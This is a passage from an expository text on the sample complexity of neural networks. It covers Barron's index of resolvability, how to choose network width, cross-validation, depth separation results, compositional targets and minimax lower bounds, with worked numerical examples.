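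*Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* uses the same count to show that networks with m units and bounded weights can improve on the sharp rate from the previous section by at most a logarithmic factor when approximating the variation space of a power of the ReLU.

### The index of resolvability

A developer who knows nothing about the target can treat all K grid networks alike, but Barron's general theorem also lets the developer favour some of them. The developer assigns each network θ a complexity L(θ), chosen so that the sum of exp(−L(θ)) over all networks is at most 1. We can interpret exp(−L(θ)) as a prior probability, or L(θ)/log 2 as the length in bits of a code for the network. Treating all networks alike means setting L(θ) = log K.

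The index of resolvability is the best achievable sum of approximation error and complexity per example:

R_n = min over θ of { ‖f₀ − f_θ‖² + λ L(θ)/n },

where λ is a positive constant. The corresponding estimator picks the network with the smallest sum of average squared training error and λL(θ)/n. With equal complexities, this is the empirical risk minimiser on the grid.

Theorem 2 holds for every λ above 5/3, or 5b²/3 when the responses lie in an interval of length b. Up to a term of order 1/n, it gives

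average excess risk ≤ γ · R_n.

The proof extends the argument about lists. The random fluctuation in a candidate's average D is at most a fraction α of its excess risk r, plus a term proportional to 1/n. The Craig–Bernstein inequality gives α = 1/(λ − 2/3) and shows that, with high probability, every candidate satisfies

(1 − α) r ≤ (average D on the sample) + λL(θ)/n + a term of order 1/n.

Since the probabilities exp(−L(θ)) add up to at most 1, the inequality can hold for all candidates at once. The estimator minimises the first two terms on the right, so the developer can replace them with those of the best candidate, whose average D is in turn at most (1 + α) times its own excess risk, plus a similar small term. Dividing by 1 − α gives

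γ = (1 + α)/(1 − α) = (3λ + 1)/(3λ − 5).

The factor γ is 7 for λ = 2 and 2.5 for λ = 3, the two values of λ that Barron quotes. The larger λ is better because it lowers both γ and γλ, the multiplier of (log K)/n, which falls from 14 to 7.5. Barron mentions that some statisticians recommend a smaller penalty, equal to twice the noise variance, but he did not know whether the theorem holds for it.

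In the example with 100 units, a million examples and λ = 3, these constants make the complexity part of the bound 7.5 × 20,600/1,000,000, or about 0.15. This is a weak guarantee, because always predicting 0.5 gives an excess risk of at most 0.25 without any data. With ten million examples, the complexity part falls to about 0.015.

### From the index to Barron's bound

Theorem 3 applies the index to targets with C_f at most C. With ε set to about 1/√m, the network from the approximation theorem is within 4vC/√m of a network on the grid, so the approximation error remains of order C²/m. The inner weights need to grow only like a power of m, so the logarithm in Lemma 2 is at most a constant times log n whenever m is below n, and log K is of order md log n. Theorem 2 then gives a risk bound for the empirical risk minimiser on the grid, with one term of order C²/m plus another of order (md/n)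 log n.

If C is unknown, the estimator can try C = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 2 log(1 + C) added to the complexity at each value. Even C = 1,000 adds only 14 to a complexity of about 20,600.

Linear regression with P coefficients has an estimation error of about the noise variance times P/n, with no logarithm. Cheang and Barron warn that dropping the logarithm from the penalty is not valid in general for neural networks. A linear model close to the target must have coefficients close to the right ones, but a network close to the target can have a unit pointing in any direction, as long as its outer weight is small. This leaves more possibilities to rule out with the sample.

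### Doing without the grid

Theorem 2 requires a search over a grid of weights, which is not how networks are trained in practice. McCaffrey and Gallant removed this requirement in *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks*. Barron reports in a closing remark that, with their extension, the developer can minimise the training error over all weights within the limits and still get a risk bound of the same form.

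The grid is then used only in the proof. If rounding moves a network's output by at most δ, it changes the squared error on any example by at most 2δ. Taking δ = 1/n makes this change negligible compared with the estimation term. In the case with a million examples, this choice requires a much finer grid, but log K rises only from 20,600 to about 43,900.

Lemma 1 fails for step units because moving the edge of a step even slightly changes the output by the step's full height at every input the edge crosses. Cheang and Barron instead compare networks only at the n training inputs and n imaginary new ones. A step unit can split these 2n points into two groups in at most (2en/(d + 1))^(d+1) ways. For 100 units, 20 input dimensions and a million examples, the logarithm of the number of combined splits is at most about 26,200, which is close to the grid count. Krzyżak and Linder used covers of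 this kind for radial units, so they also did not have to round the parameters.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting splits leads to another measure of the size of a class, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. A single step unit has VC dimension d + 1. The pseudo-dimension extends this to numerical outputs by setting a threshold at each input and labeling the output by whether it is above or below the threshold. A class with dimension V can label n inputs in at most (en/V)^V ways when n is at least V, so V log n replaces log K. Deng and colleagues quote an upper bound of order PL log P on the pseudo-dimension of ReLU networks, which holds even if the weights are unbounded. For one hidden layer, this is again roughly the number of parameters times logarithmic factors.

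Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the n training inputs. A class that matches random signs well can also fit noise well. If the absolute outer weights of a network add up to at most M, the network can match the signs at most M times as well as the best single unit, however many units it has. Rademacher complexity can therefore stay small even when a network has many parameters, which makes it the usual tool for networks with more parameters than examples.

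## How large should the network be, and how many examples does a target error need?

A wider network lowers the approximation term of Barron's bound and raises the estimation term, so for a given number of examples, some width minimizes their sum. Setting this minimum equal to a target error and solving for the number of examples gives a number large enough to guarantee that error.

### Balancing the two terms

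Write C for an upper limit on the target's Barron constant C_f, and set the two unspecified constants in the theorem to 1. The bound on the excess risk is then

B(m) = C²/m + (m d log n)/n.

Its derivative with respect to m is −C²/m² + (d log n)/n, which is zero at

m = C · (n/(d log n))^(1/2).

At this width the two terms are equal, so the bound is twice either of them:

2C · ((d log n)/n)^(1/2).

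The best width grows slightly more slowly than the square root of n, the number of examples. With a hundred times as many examples, the best width is a little less than ten times as large, so the number of examples per parameter rises.

To find out how many examples guarantee an excess risk of ε, set the bound equal to ε and solve for n:

n = 4C² d log n / ε².

The unknown n also appears on the right, but its logarithm changes so slowly that a few rounds of guessing and correcting are enough to find n. The matching width is 2C²/ε, which does not depend on the number of inputs. Halving ε doubles the width and slightly more than quadruples the number of examples. For ReLU units, using the sharp approximation rate would change this only a little. With 20 inputs, it raises the exponent of n in the bound from 0.5 to about 0.53.

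### A worked example

Suppose the target is 0.5 + 0.5·cos(10x₁), so that C_f = 5. There are 20 inputs, and the developer does not know that only x₁ affects the target. The responses lie between 0 and 1. For the arithmetic, we still assume that all the hidden constants are 1, which Barron did not prove.

With a million examples, log n is 13.8 and n/(d log n) is about 3,620. Its square root is about 60, so the best width is about 300 units and the bound is about 0.17. Such a network has about 6,600 parameters, or one for every 150 examples.

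This is a weak guarantee. The bound only drops below 0.25, which always predicting 0.5 achieves without data, at about 410,000 examples. Smaller errors need far more:

| Target excess risk | Examples | Units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 410,000 | 200 | 4,401 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 million | 500 | 11,001 |
| 0.05 | 13 million | 1,000 | 22,001 |
| 0.01 | 400 million | 5,000 | 110,001 |

Excess risk is a squared error, so the last row corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1 between the prediction and the target.

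### When the width does not suit the sample

The next table keeps C = 5 and d = 20 and varies the width.

| Units | Approximation term | Bound with 1 million examples | Bound with 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| 150 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 300 | 0.083 | 0.166 | 0.084 |
| 600 | 0.042 | 0.207 | 0.044 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 1.387 | 0.023 |

With 50 units, the bound cannot fall below 0.5 for any number of examples, because the approximation term does not depend on n. With 5,000 units and a million examples, the bound is 1.387, which is useless because the squared error of a clipped prediction cannot exceed 1. A network of 5,000 units would be the best choice with about 400 million examples.

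The width only needs to be roughly right. If it is k times the best width, the bound is (k + 1/k)/2 times its minimum, so doubling or halving the best width raises the bound by 25%, while a width ten times too large or too small multiplies it by about 5.

The estimation term bounds the error of the worst network that fits the sample, and a typical one may do better. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit noiseless data to a chosen precision. If a ReLU network of width w and depth l already explains the data, a network of width W and depth L picked this way misses that precision on at most a fraction of order wlWL/n of new inputs, up to logarithms. Doubling W doubles this limit, although it roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Nobody can run this learner in practice, but the result suggests that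 an oversized network raises the error less than its parameter count implies.

### Choosing the width when C_f is unknown

The best width depends on C_f, which developers generally do not know. Theorem 4 in Barron's 1994 paper lets the data choose the width. The developer fits a network of every width and keeps the one that minimises

average squared training error + λ(L(θ) + 2 log(1 + m))/n.

Here L(θ) is the complexity of the weights and λ is the penalty multiplier from the previous section. The term 2 log(1 + m) is a penalty for the width m. It lets the same theorem cover networks of all widths, just as the 2 log(1 + C) penalty handles an unknown C. For 300 units it is only about 11, while m d log n, a proxy for the complexity of the weights, is about 83,000.

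The average excess risk is then at most a constant times the index of resolvability, which is now also minimised over all widths. For a target with a finite C_f, this is of order C_f·((d/n) log n)^(1/2), the same order as if the developer had known C_f and picked the best width. Barron notes that the search can stop at n/d units, which is 50,000 in the example, and that the best width is typically much smaller.

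Theorem 4 also removes the need for fixed limits on the weights. The developer chooses a prior probability density p for the weights, divides the space of weights into small cells, and sets L(θ) to minus the logarithm of the probability of the cell that contains θ. L(θ) combines log(1/p(θ)), which is large for improbable weights, with a term that depends on the cell size and comes to about 6 per parameter for 300 units and 20 inputs. Ordinary maximum a posteriori estimation, which looks for the most probable weights, uses only log(1/p(θ)). The cell-size term makes networks of different widths comparable.

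Suppose the weights are independent under p, each with a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. Going from 300 to 301 units then adds at least about 170 to the complexity. With λ = 3 and a million examples, the extra unit has to lower the average squared training error by about 0.0005 to be worth including. A standard normal density does not meet the theorem's condition because it gives too little probability to the large inner weights of steep sigmoids. Barron suggests increasing the variance of the inner weights as the network gets wider.

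### Held-out data instead of a penalty

*Nonasymptotic bounds on the L2 error of neural network regression estimates* (Hamers and Kohler, 2006) describes a more common way to choose the width. The developer holds out some examples, fits networks of various widths to the rest, and keeps the one with the smallest error on the held-out examples. Hamers and Kohler note that networks chosen this way satisfy bounds similar to those for a width chosen in advance.

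Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, worked out what this costs for functions with yes-or-no values. If the developer holds out a fraction q of the examples and compares M sizes, the error is at most the best sum of approximation and estimation error with (1 − q)n examples, plus a term of order

((log M)/(qn))^(1/2).

In the worked example, holding out 10% leaves 900,000 examples for fitting, which raises the balanced bound from 0.166 to 0.175. Comparing 3,600 widths on the other 100,000 examples adds about 0.009 with the constant set to 1. Both increases are small compared with the bound.

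Kearns also tested how much of the sample to hold out. The target divided the interval from 0 to 1 into equal segments with alternating labels, and the sample had 5,000 examples with 30% of the labels flipped. With 10 segments, any held-out share between 10% and 50% gave nearly the same error. With 100 segments, holding out 50% was clearly too much. A share of about 10% was close to the best for 10, 100 and 500 segments.

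Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, then compared held-out data with two penalty methods on the same kind of problem, with 100 segments and 20% of the labels flipped. One penalty came from Vapnik's theory. The other was the minimum description length principle, which picks the function that gives the shortest combined code for the function and its mistakes. No method was the best at every sample size:

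- Below about 1,000 examples, minimum description length had the lowest error.
- From about 1,000 to 2,500 examples, Vapnik's penalty had the lowest error, because minimum description length was still choosing functions that fitted all the noise.
- Held-out data came in between in both ranges, and beyond 2,500 examples the three methods were similar.

Halving Vapnik's penalty helped with small samples, but then the method overfitted larger ones.

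Kearns and colleagues also proved that no fixed penalty works for every problem if it depends only on the training error and the function's size relative to n. Their proof uses two problems. In the first, all the true labels are "no" and some are flipped at random. More complex functions fit the sample steadily better but predict worse, so the simplest function is best. In the second, the label indicates whether the number of ones among the first n/2 input bits is odd. The training error stays flat as the function grows, then drops to zero when it can use all n/2 bits. Any such penalty selects either too complex a function in the first problem or too simple a function in the second. In at least one of them, the resulting error stays above the best possible by an amount that does not shrink with n. Held-out data identify the right size in both.

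This does not contradict Barron's Theorem 4. There are 2^(n/2) parities of n/2 bits, so the complexity per example is about 0.35. With λ = 3, the penalty alone exceeds 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is informative only when the complexity is small compared with the sample size, as it is for a network with 6,600 parameters and a million examples. Holding out a fraction q of the n examples also makes learning fail if it succeeds only above some threshold between (1 − q)n and n examples.

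### Niyogi and Girosi's slower estimation term

The best size also depends on how the theorem bounds the estimation error. In the same year as Barron's paper, Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, analysed radial basis function networks whose units are Gaussian bumps around adjustable centres. Their targets are, up to a fixed scale, limits of weighted averages of these bumps. With high probability, the excess risk is at most of order

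1/m + ((m d log(mn))/n)^(1/2).

The approximation term shrinks as fast as Barron's, but the estimation term now has a square root, which makes it larger when the quantity under the root is below 1. With the constants set to 1, as in the worked example above, Niyogi and Girosi found a best width of about (4n/(d log n))^(1/3). The bound at that width shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many examples, compared with about four for Barron's.

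The table compares the two calculations for 20 inputs. It uses C = 1 in Barron's bound because the scale of the target is one of the constants that Niyogi and Girosi set to 1. It also replaces log(mn) with log n in their bound.

| | Barron | Niyogi and Girosi |
|---|---|---|
| Best width with 1 million examples | 60 | 24 |
| Bound at that width | 0.033 | 0.12 |
| Examples for an excess risk of 0.1 | 91,000 | 2.0 million |
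| Examples for an excess risk of 0.05 | 410,000 | 18 million |

The square root comes from their proof, which bounds the gap between training error and risk for all networks at once, like the crude argument for finite lists in the previous section. Krzyżak and Linder's 1998 bound for squared error has no square root and matches Barron's rate for a broad family of radial units. A developer who followed the 1994 formula would have used a smaller network and asked for 20 times as many examples, neither of which the guarantee requires.

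### Trading units for examples or for precision

A developer who wants a given error does not have to use the balanced width. Niyogi and Girosi plotted the pairs of width and sample size that give the same guarantee, and suggested choosing among them by cost. With C = 5 and d = 20, Barron's bound guarantees an excess risk of 0.1 with 3.0 million examples for 500 units, 5.6 million for 300 units, and 23 million for 260 units. With 250 units or fewer, no sample is large enough. Using more than 500 units also raises the requirement, to 4.1 million examples for 1,000 units.

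The precision of the weights can also be part of the tradeoff. In *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) considered targets with bounded slope and networks with 19 hidden layers of width W, each weight stored in b bits. They designed an activation for which the squared approximation error is of order (W²b)^(−2/d) and the estimation error is of order W²b/n. Both orders depend on W and b only through W²b, which is roughly the number of bits in the network, so any combination with W²b of order n^(d/(d+2)) reaches the minimax rate.

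With 20 inputs, a million examples and constants of 1, the product of squared layer width and bits per weight is about 285,000. The network could have layers of 377 units with 2-bit weights or layers of 43 units with 154-bit weights. This exchange has a limit for ReLU networks, because at a fixed size their worst-case error stops falling once the weights are precise enough.

### Why the sample size is not a forecast

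Three million examples are enough for an excess risk of 0.1 if C_f is at most 5, the hidden constants are 1, and training finds the best fit. Fewer may also be enough.

The sample requirement is very sensitive to C_f. Adding the ripple 0.01·cos(1000x₁) to the target changes the target's value by at most 0.01, but raises C_f from 5 to 15 and the sample requirement from 3 million to 31 million. Fitting a network without the ripple would barely increase the error. A finite sample with noisy responses can hardly show whether such a ripple exists, so the data do not determine C_f.

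The hidden constants matter just as much. If the approximation term has a constant A and the estimation term a constant B, the required number of examples grows by a little more than a factor of AB, because of the logarithm. In Barron's general theorem with λ = 3, the factors of 2.5 and 7.5 alone raise the requirement from 3 million examples to about 68 million.

Hamers and Kohler give a rare example in which the looseness of the constants is measurable. They assume that the inputs take only K different values and that the responses lie between −1 and 1. For a network with K − 1 units, their general theorem bounds the average excess risk by

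101 · (2d + 5) · log(48e·n³) · K/n.

With 20 inputs, a million examples and K = 1,000, the general bound is about 210, although the squared error cannot exceed 4. Hamers and Kohler then observe that a network this size predicts the average response at every input value in the sample and errs by at most 2 elsewhere. This gives a bound of about 3.5·K/n, or 0.0035, for the same network under the same assumptions. They attribute the gap, a factor of about 60,000, to the difficulty of the worst-case analysis and of counting neural networks.

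Finally, the bound has to hold for the hardest target with C_f at most 5, and the target in the worked example is much easier. It is a single wave, for which the squared approximation error falls like 1/m² instead of 1/m. Replacing C²/m with C²/m², again with constants of 1, gives a best width of 57 units for a million examples and lowers the bound from 0.17 to 0.023. An excess risk of 0.1 then takes about 94,000 examples instead of three million. Barron's penalised estimator would benefit even if the developer didn't know that the target is a single wave, because its guarantee depends on how well networks approximate the actual target.

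## What does depth change?

The bounds so far apply to networks with one hidden layer. With the same number of weights, a deeper network has a larger estimation term. But for some target functions, its approximation term is so much smaller that the network needs far fewer examples.

### The estimation term

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out both terms for ReLU networks with L hidden layers. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and at most S of them are nonzero. If the target and the network's outputs are bounded and the noise is normal, the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most a constant times

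A² + (S/n) · log(n · d · S^L).

Here A is the largest gap over all inputs between the target and the best such network. The logarithm equals log n + log d + L log S, so the estimation term is roughly the number of nonzero weights times the depth, divided by the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound on the pseudo-dimension of networks with unbounded weights, of order PL log P, has the same form.

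The factor L comes from the grid in Barron's proof. A rounding error in the first layer of a deep network passes through all the later layers. A unit that adds up W outputs with weights of up to 1 can multiply the error by W, so L layers can multiply it by W^L. The grid has to be finer by the same factor, which adds L log W to the logarithm of the number of grid values for each weight.

With 10,000 nonzero weights, 100 inputs, a million examples and constants set to 1, the term is 0.28 for one hidden layer and 1.1 for ten.

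Weights equal to zero add almost nothing to the bound, because units without any nonzero weights are not counted. The bound therefore allows a network to have more weights than training examples. Schmidt-Hieber's example of such a network is AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. However, the theorem requires most of the weights to be zero, and ordinary training of a fully connected network does not make them zero.

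### What extra layers can compute

For targets with a finite Barron constant, extra layers help only a little. Ma and Yang proved that a deep ReLU network with S nonzero weights approximates a function in the spectral Barron class with a squared error of order S^(−1−2s/d), up to logarithms, and used this bound to find the minimax rate for the class. For s = 1 and 20 inputs, the error decays with exponent 1.1, compared with 1.05 in earlier bounds for one hidden layer of ReLU units.

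Depth helps much more with multiplication. Take the tent function g, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU units compute it. Applying g to its own output gives two tents, and k applications give 2^(k−1) tents. The square of x then follows from the identity

x − x² = g(x)/4 + g(g(x))/16 + g(g(g(x)))/64 + …

Each extra layer adds one more term to the approximation of x² and divides the largest possible error by four. Ten layers with a few units each compute x² to within 0.0000003. A network with one hidden layer needs more than 700 units for the same accuracy, because each unit adds only one bend. A network that can compute squares can also compute products, because uv = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2.

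Deep ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, but they can approximate polynomials efficiently. Since a smooth function is close to a polynomial on any small region, these networks can exploit any degree of smoothness. Schmidt-Hieber's theory therefore uses a depth proportional to log n, where n is the sample size.

### Targets made of small pieces

Many functions of 100 variables consist of steps that each involve only a few. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets of the form

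f₀ = g_q(… g₁(g₀(x))),

where every output of a stage depends on at most t outputs of the stage before and has β bounded derivatives. Both numbers can differ between stages.

Take a single piece. A deep network with S nonzero weights approximates it with a squared error of order S^(−2β/t), up to logarithms. Balancing this against S/n gives S = n^(t/(2β+t)) and an excess risk of order

n^(−2β/(2β+t)).

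This is Stone's rate with t in place of d. When the later stages have bounded slope, they enlarge an error in this piece by at most a constant factor, so the piece with the slowest rate determines the rate for the whole target. Steeper stages enlarge errors more. For example, a square root turns an error of 0.01 near zero into 0.1, so a piece inside a square root counts as having only half its smoothness.

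Suppose the target combines 100 inputs in pairs, then combines the 50 results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes 99 two-variable functions in seven stages. The table compares this target with a general function of 100 inputs and with a sum of 100 one-variable functions. The sum is easy because the final addition is perfectly smooth, even though it involves all 100 terms.

| Target with 100 inputs | Exponent, β = 1 | Data multiplier to halve the excess risk | Exponent, β = 2 | Data multiplier to halve the excess risk |
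|---|---|---|---|---|
| General function | 1/51 | about 2 × 10^15 | 1/26 | 67 million |
| Built from two-variable functions | 1/2 | 4 | 2/3 | 2.8 |
| Sum of one-variable functions | 2/3 | 2.8 | 4/5 | 2.4 |

The developer does not have to know which inputs belong together, because the empirical risk minimiser can choose which weights are nonzero. The developer still has to choose S well, though Schmidt-Hieber thinks a penalty on the number of nonzero weights might do this automatically. He also proved a matching lower bound for targets like the one in the example, so no method can have a faster worst-case rate.

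The theorem's rate has an extra factor of log³ n, which Schmidt-Hieber thinks is largely an artefact of the proof, and an unspecified constant that may depend on d. If that constant is 1 and β = 1, the bound for the pairwise target falls below 0.1 only at about 17 billion examples. The constant can be far larger, because it can depend on d even when the exponent does not, as for a product of d one-variable functions. Schmidt-Hieber's limit on the size of that product's derivatives contains a factor of 2^d, which is about 10^30 for 100 inputs.

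He also compared networks with wavelet estimators, which use a fixed set of basis functions. For targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α of at most 1, the network's exponent is 2α/(2α + 1), while the wavelet exponent is at most 2α/(2α + d). As in Barron's comparison with fixed bases, this advantage comes from adjustable inner weights rather than depth, because the target varies in only one direction and one hidden layer can also approximate it well.

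### Compositions of Barron functions

A function with a finite Barron constant can depend on all the inputs, so it can serve as a larger building block than a two-variable function. The question is which combinations of such blocks still have a small Barron constant.

The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A sum of 100 functions with C_f = 3 has a constant of up to 300, and with inputs in a ball of radius 1, Barron's bound on the squared error, (2C_f)²/m, is then 360,000/m. The constant of a sum grows at most linearly with the number of terms, whereas the constant of a product can grow exponentially with the number of factors. A deeper network can compute the factors first and multiply them later, so only the constants of the separate steps matter.

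Lee, Ge and colleagues proved a version of Barron's theorem for compositions of functions in *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017). If a target applies l functions in turn, each with a finite Barron constant and a slope of at most 1, then a network with l hidden layers can approximate it. About 4C²/ε² units are enough to approximate a one-output function with constant C to within an error of ε, and the errors of the l steps add up to at most lε. For two such functions with C = 3 and ε = 0.05, 14,400 units in each hidden layer give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, excluding a small fraction of inputs.

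The proof applies Barron's theorem one layer at a time. The second layer receives the first layer's approximate outputs, and the theorem still applies because it holds for any input distribution on a bounded region. Some of these outputs can land slightly outside the region where the second function is normally used, so that function must have a finite Barron constant on a somewhat larger region.

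Lee and colleagues also constructed a function that needs the second step. It is zero except on a thin spherical shell, where it rises and falls sharply. Its Fourier transform has a lot of magnitude at high frequencies in every direction, and its Barron constant grows exponentially with d. But the function is a composition of two simple functions, the squared length |x|² and a bump in one variable, whose Barron constants grow only polynomially with d. Barron suggested giving the network the squares of the inputs, which a first hidden layer can learn to compute.

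This result alone does not prove that one hidden layer is inadequate, because a small network can still approximate a function with a large Barron constant well, as the majority vote shows. Eldan and Shamir had already proved that no network with one hidden layer can approximate a similar radial function well unless its width is exponential in d.

The variation space of ReLU units has a similar limit. Each ReLU unit bends along a flat surface, and *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) notes that no function in the space can have a kink along a curved surface. The space therefore excludes the cone max(1 − |x|, 0), which has a kink along the unit sphere. It does contain |x|, which is proportional to the average of |a·x| over all directions a, and applying one more ReLU unit to 1 − |x| gives the cone. So a network with two hidden layers can represent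 the cone exactly if the first layer is infinitely wide, but this does not determine how many units a finite approximation needs.

### Classifiers with a Barron boundary

A classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so its Barron constant is infinite. Caragea and colleagues instead assume that, within each of several boxes, the boundary is a surface x₁ = b(x₂, …, x_d), where b has a finite Barron constant. The label is 1 on one side of the surface and 0 on the other.

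The simpler assumption that the label is 1 wherever some function with a small Barron constant is positive would exclude nothing, as Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021) point out in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*. A smooth function can take any pattern of signs on any finite set of points, and multiplying it by a small positive number shrinks its Barron constant without changing the signs. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension, and no method can learn it.

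Caragea and colleagues approximate the classifier with a network of three hidden layers that computes b approximately, compares the result with x₁ using a steep ramp, and joins the boxes. With N units, b is accurate to order N^(−1/2), so the network misclassifies inputs only in a strip of that width along the boundary. If the inputs are spread evenly, the share it misclassifies is also of order N^(−1/2), times a power of d. If the inputs can concentrate arbitrarily strongly near the boundary, no rate is possible.

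For n training examples with noise-free labels, they proved that the risk, meaning the share of new inputs the network misclassifies, is at most of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithms and a power of d. The exponent comes from balancing N^(−1/2) against an estimation term of order (N/n)^(1/2), which gives N of order n^(1/2).

The square root in the estimation term is unnecessary here. Without label noise, a classifier that errs on a share ε of inputs fits all n examples with a probability of about exp(−nε). Among K candidates, the bad ones disappear once ε is well above (log K)/n. Balancing N^(−1/2) against N/n gives an error of order n^(−1/3). Petersen and Voigtlaender found the best possible exponent for these boundaries,

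(d + 2)/(3d + 2),

which is 0.355 for 20 inputs and approaches 1/3 as d grows. They proved that deep networks that minimise the hinge loss, a standard substitute for counting mistakes, nearly achieve it. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data, instead of 16 times under the earlier bound.

Label noise makes the problem harder. Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, let the label be random and assume that the probability of a 1 is locally well approximated by small networks, even if it jumps. Their networks minimise the logistic loss, which developers commonly use in practice. The excess classification risk is of order

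n^(−(1+α)/(3(2+α))),

up to logarithms, and no method can do better over this class. The exponent α measures how rarely the probability is close to 1/2. If nothing limits this, α = 0 and the exponent is 1/6, so halving the excess risk takes 64 times as much data. If the probability is never close to 1/2, α is infinite, the exponent is 1/3 and the multiplier is 8. None of these rates deteriorates exponentially with d, but all are slower than Barron's n^(−1/2) for squared error.

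### Depth and sample size when the weights are small

Comparing widths is not very informative when developers can make networks as wide as they like. Instead of limiting width, developers often limit the size of the weights with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks with one hidden layer then need more training examples than networks with two. They call these networks depth two and depth three because they count the output layer.

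Their inputs are pairs of random unit vectors u and v with k coordinates each, so d = 2k. The target is

f₀ = sawtooth(√k · (u·v)),

where the sawtooth has 3k teeth between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. The factor √k is there because u·v is typically about 1/√k. With two hidden layers, the first can approximate the products in u·v and the second computes the sawtooth exactly.

- **One hidden layer:** for large k, the expected squared error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples exceeds 2^(ck), for some constant c > 0. This holds for every strength of weight decay, even if the developer picks the strength with full knowledge of the target.
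- **Two hidden layers:** about k^15/ε² examples are enough for an error of ε with high probability. The network is the one with the smallest weights among those whose training error is at most ε/4, and it needs only polynomial width.

The lower bound uses Barron's sampling argument in reverse. If a network with one hidden layer has a sum of squared weights of 2R, sampling its units gives a network with about 3R²/ε² units that is within ε of it. Daniely had shown that small networks of this kind cannot approximate such a target, so any network with one hidden layer that does approximate it must have an R exponential in k. But some network with one hidden layer fits all n examples exactly with an R that grows only slightly faster than n. Until the sample is exponentially large, weight decay therefore selects a network with smaller weights that does not approximate the target.

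For two hidden layers, a good approximation has an R of order k^(5/2). A Rademacher complexity argument bounds the gap between training error and risk by a term of order R³/√n, so a sample size of order k^15 is enough to keep the gap below a fixed level.

Parkinson and colleagues also proved that if one hidden layer can learn a target from a number of examples that is polynomial in the dimension, so can two, because the extra layer can pass its inputs on. Their bound on the number of examples two layers need is loose, at roughly the sixth power of the number one layer needs, so 1,000 examples for one layer gives a bound of about 10^18 for two.

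If the constants are 1, the separation appears only in very high dimensions, because 2^k exceeds k^15 only from about k = 100, or 200 inputs, where both are near 10^30 examples. Parkinson and colleagues expect that two hidden layers need far fewer examples than their proven bound. They caution that the target oscillates faster as k grows, so it may not resemble the functions people want to learn in practice. Nobody has proved a separation of this kind for targets whose slope stays bounded as the dimension grows, and the theorem does not cover training by gradient descent.

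## Are these sample requirements the best possible?

In the worked example, Barron's bound guarantees an excess risk of 0.1 with three million examples. Another network, or a method that uses no network, might need far fewer. Ruling this out requires a minimax lower bound, a proof that no method can do better on every target in the class. For targets with a finite Barron constant, such a bound shows that the rate can improve only slightly. With 20 inputs, the worst-case excess risk can fall no faster than n^(−0.524), compared with n^(−0.5) in Barron's bound.

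### How to prove that no method can do better

The proof reduces estimation to identifying one function from a list. The list contains M functions from the class, any two of which differ by at least 2δ in root-mean-square distance. One of them is picked at random as the target, and n noisy examples are generated from it. If a method estimates the target with a root-mean-square error below δ, the function on the list closest to the estimate must be the target. So if no method can reliably identify the target, no method can reliably get a squared error below δ².

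How well the examples identify the target depends on the noise and on how close together the functions are. Suppose that no two functions on the list are more than r apart and that the noise is normal with variance σ². Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then implies that every method picks the wrong function with probability at least

1 − (n r²/(2σ²) + log 2)/log M.

A list of 2^125 functions has log M of about 87. With r = 0.01, a noise variance of 1/4 and 200,000 examples, n r²/(2σ²) is 40, so every method picks the wrong function more than half the time.

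The list should therefore contain as many functions as possible, close together but at least 2δ apart. Ma and Yang build such a list for the spectral Barron class from cosine waves. The argument is simplest if all the waves have the same height. It uses K of the uncorrelated waves from Barron's lower bound for fixed basis functions. Each belongs to the class, up to a constant factor, if its height is K^(−s/d). The sum of any subset of these waves, divided by K, is also in the class.

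There are 2^K subsets. A standard result from coding theory supplies at least 2^(K/8) of them such that any two differ in at least K/8 waves. Each differing wave contributes half of its squared height, K^(−2−2s/d)/2, to the squared gap between two functions. The squared gaps therefore all lie between 1/16 and 1/2 of

K^(−1−2s/d).

By Fano's inequality, n examples cannot identify the target while n·K^(−1−2s/d) is below a small multiple of K. The two are equal when K = n^(d/(2d+2s)), and at that K the squared gap is of order

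n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)).

No method's worst-case excess risk can fall faster than this rate. Ma and Yang use a more general technique that Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron published in 1999. It works with the metric entropy of the whole class, and it makes their lower bound smaller by a power of log n.

### Networks that reach the limit

Ma and Yang also proved that deep ReLU networks reach this rate, up to logarithms. Their proof relies on the approximation rate given earlier for deep networks with S nonzero weights. That rate holds even for the largest error over all inputs. They construct the approximating network in three steps:

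1. Replace the target by a sum of N waves. Earlier work had shown that the largest gap is then of order N^(−1/2−s/d), up to a logarithm.
2. Drop the fastest waves. Membership in the class forces these to be small, so dropping them does not change the order of the error.
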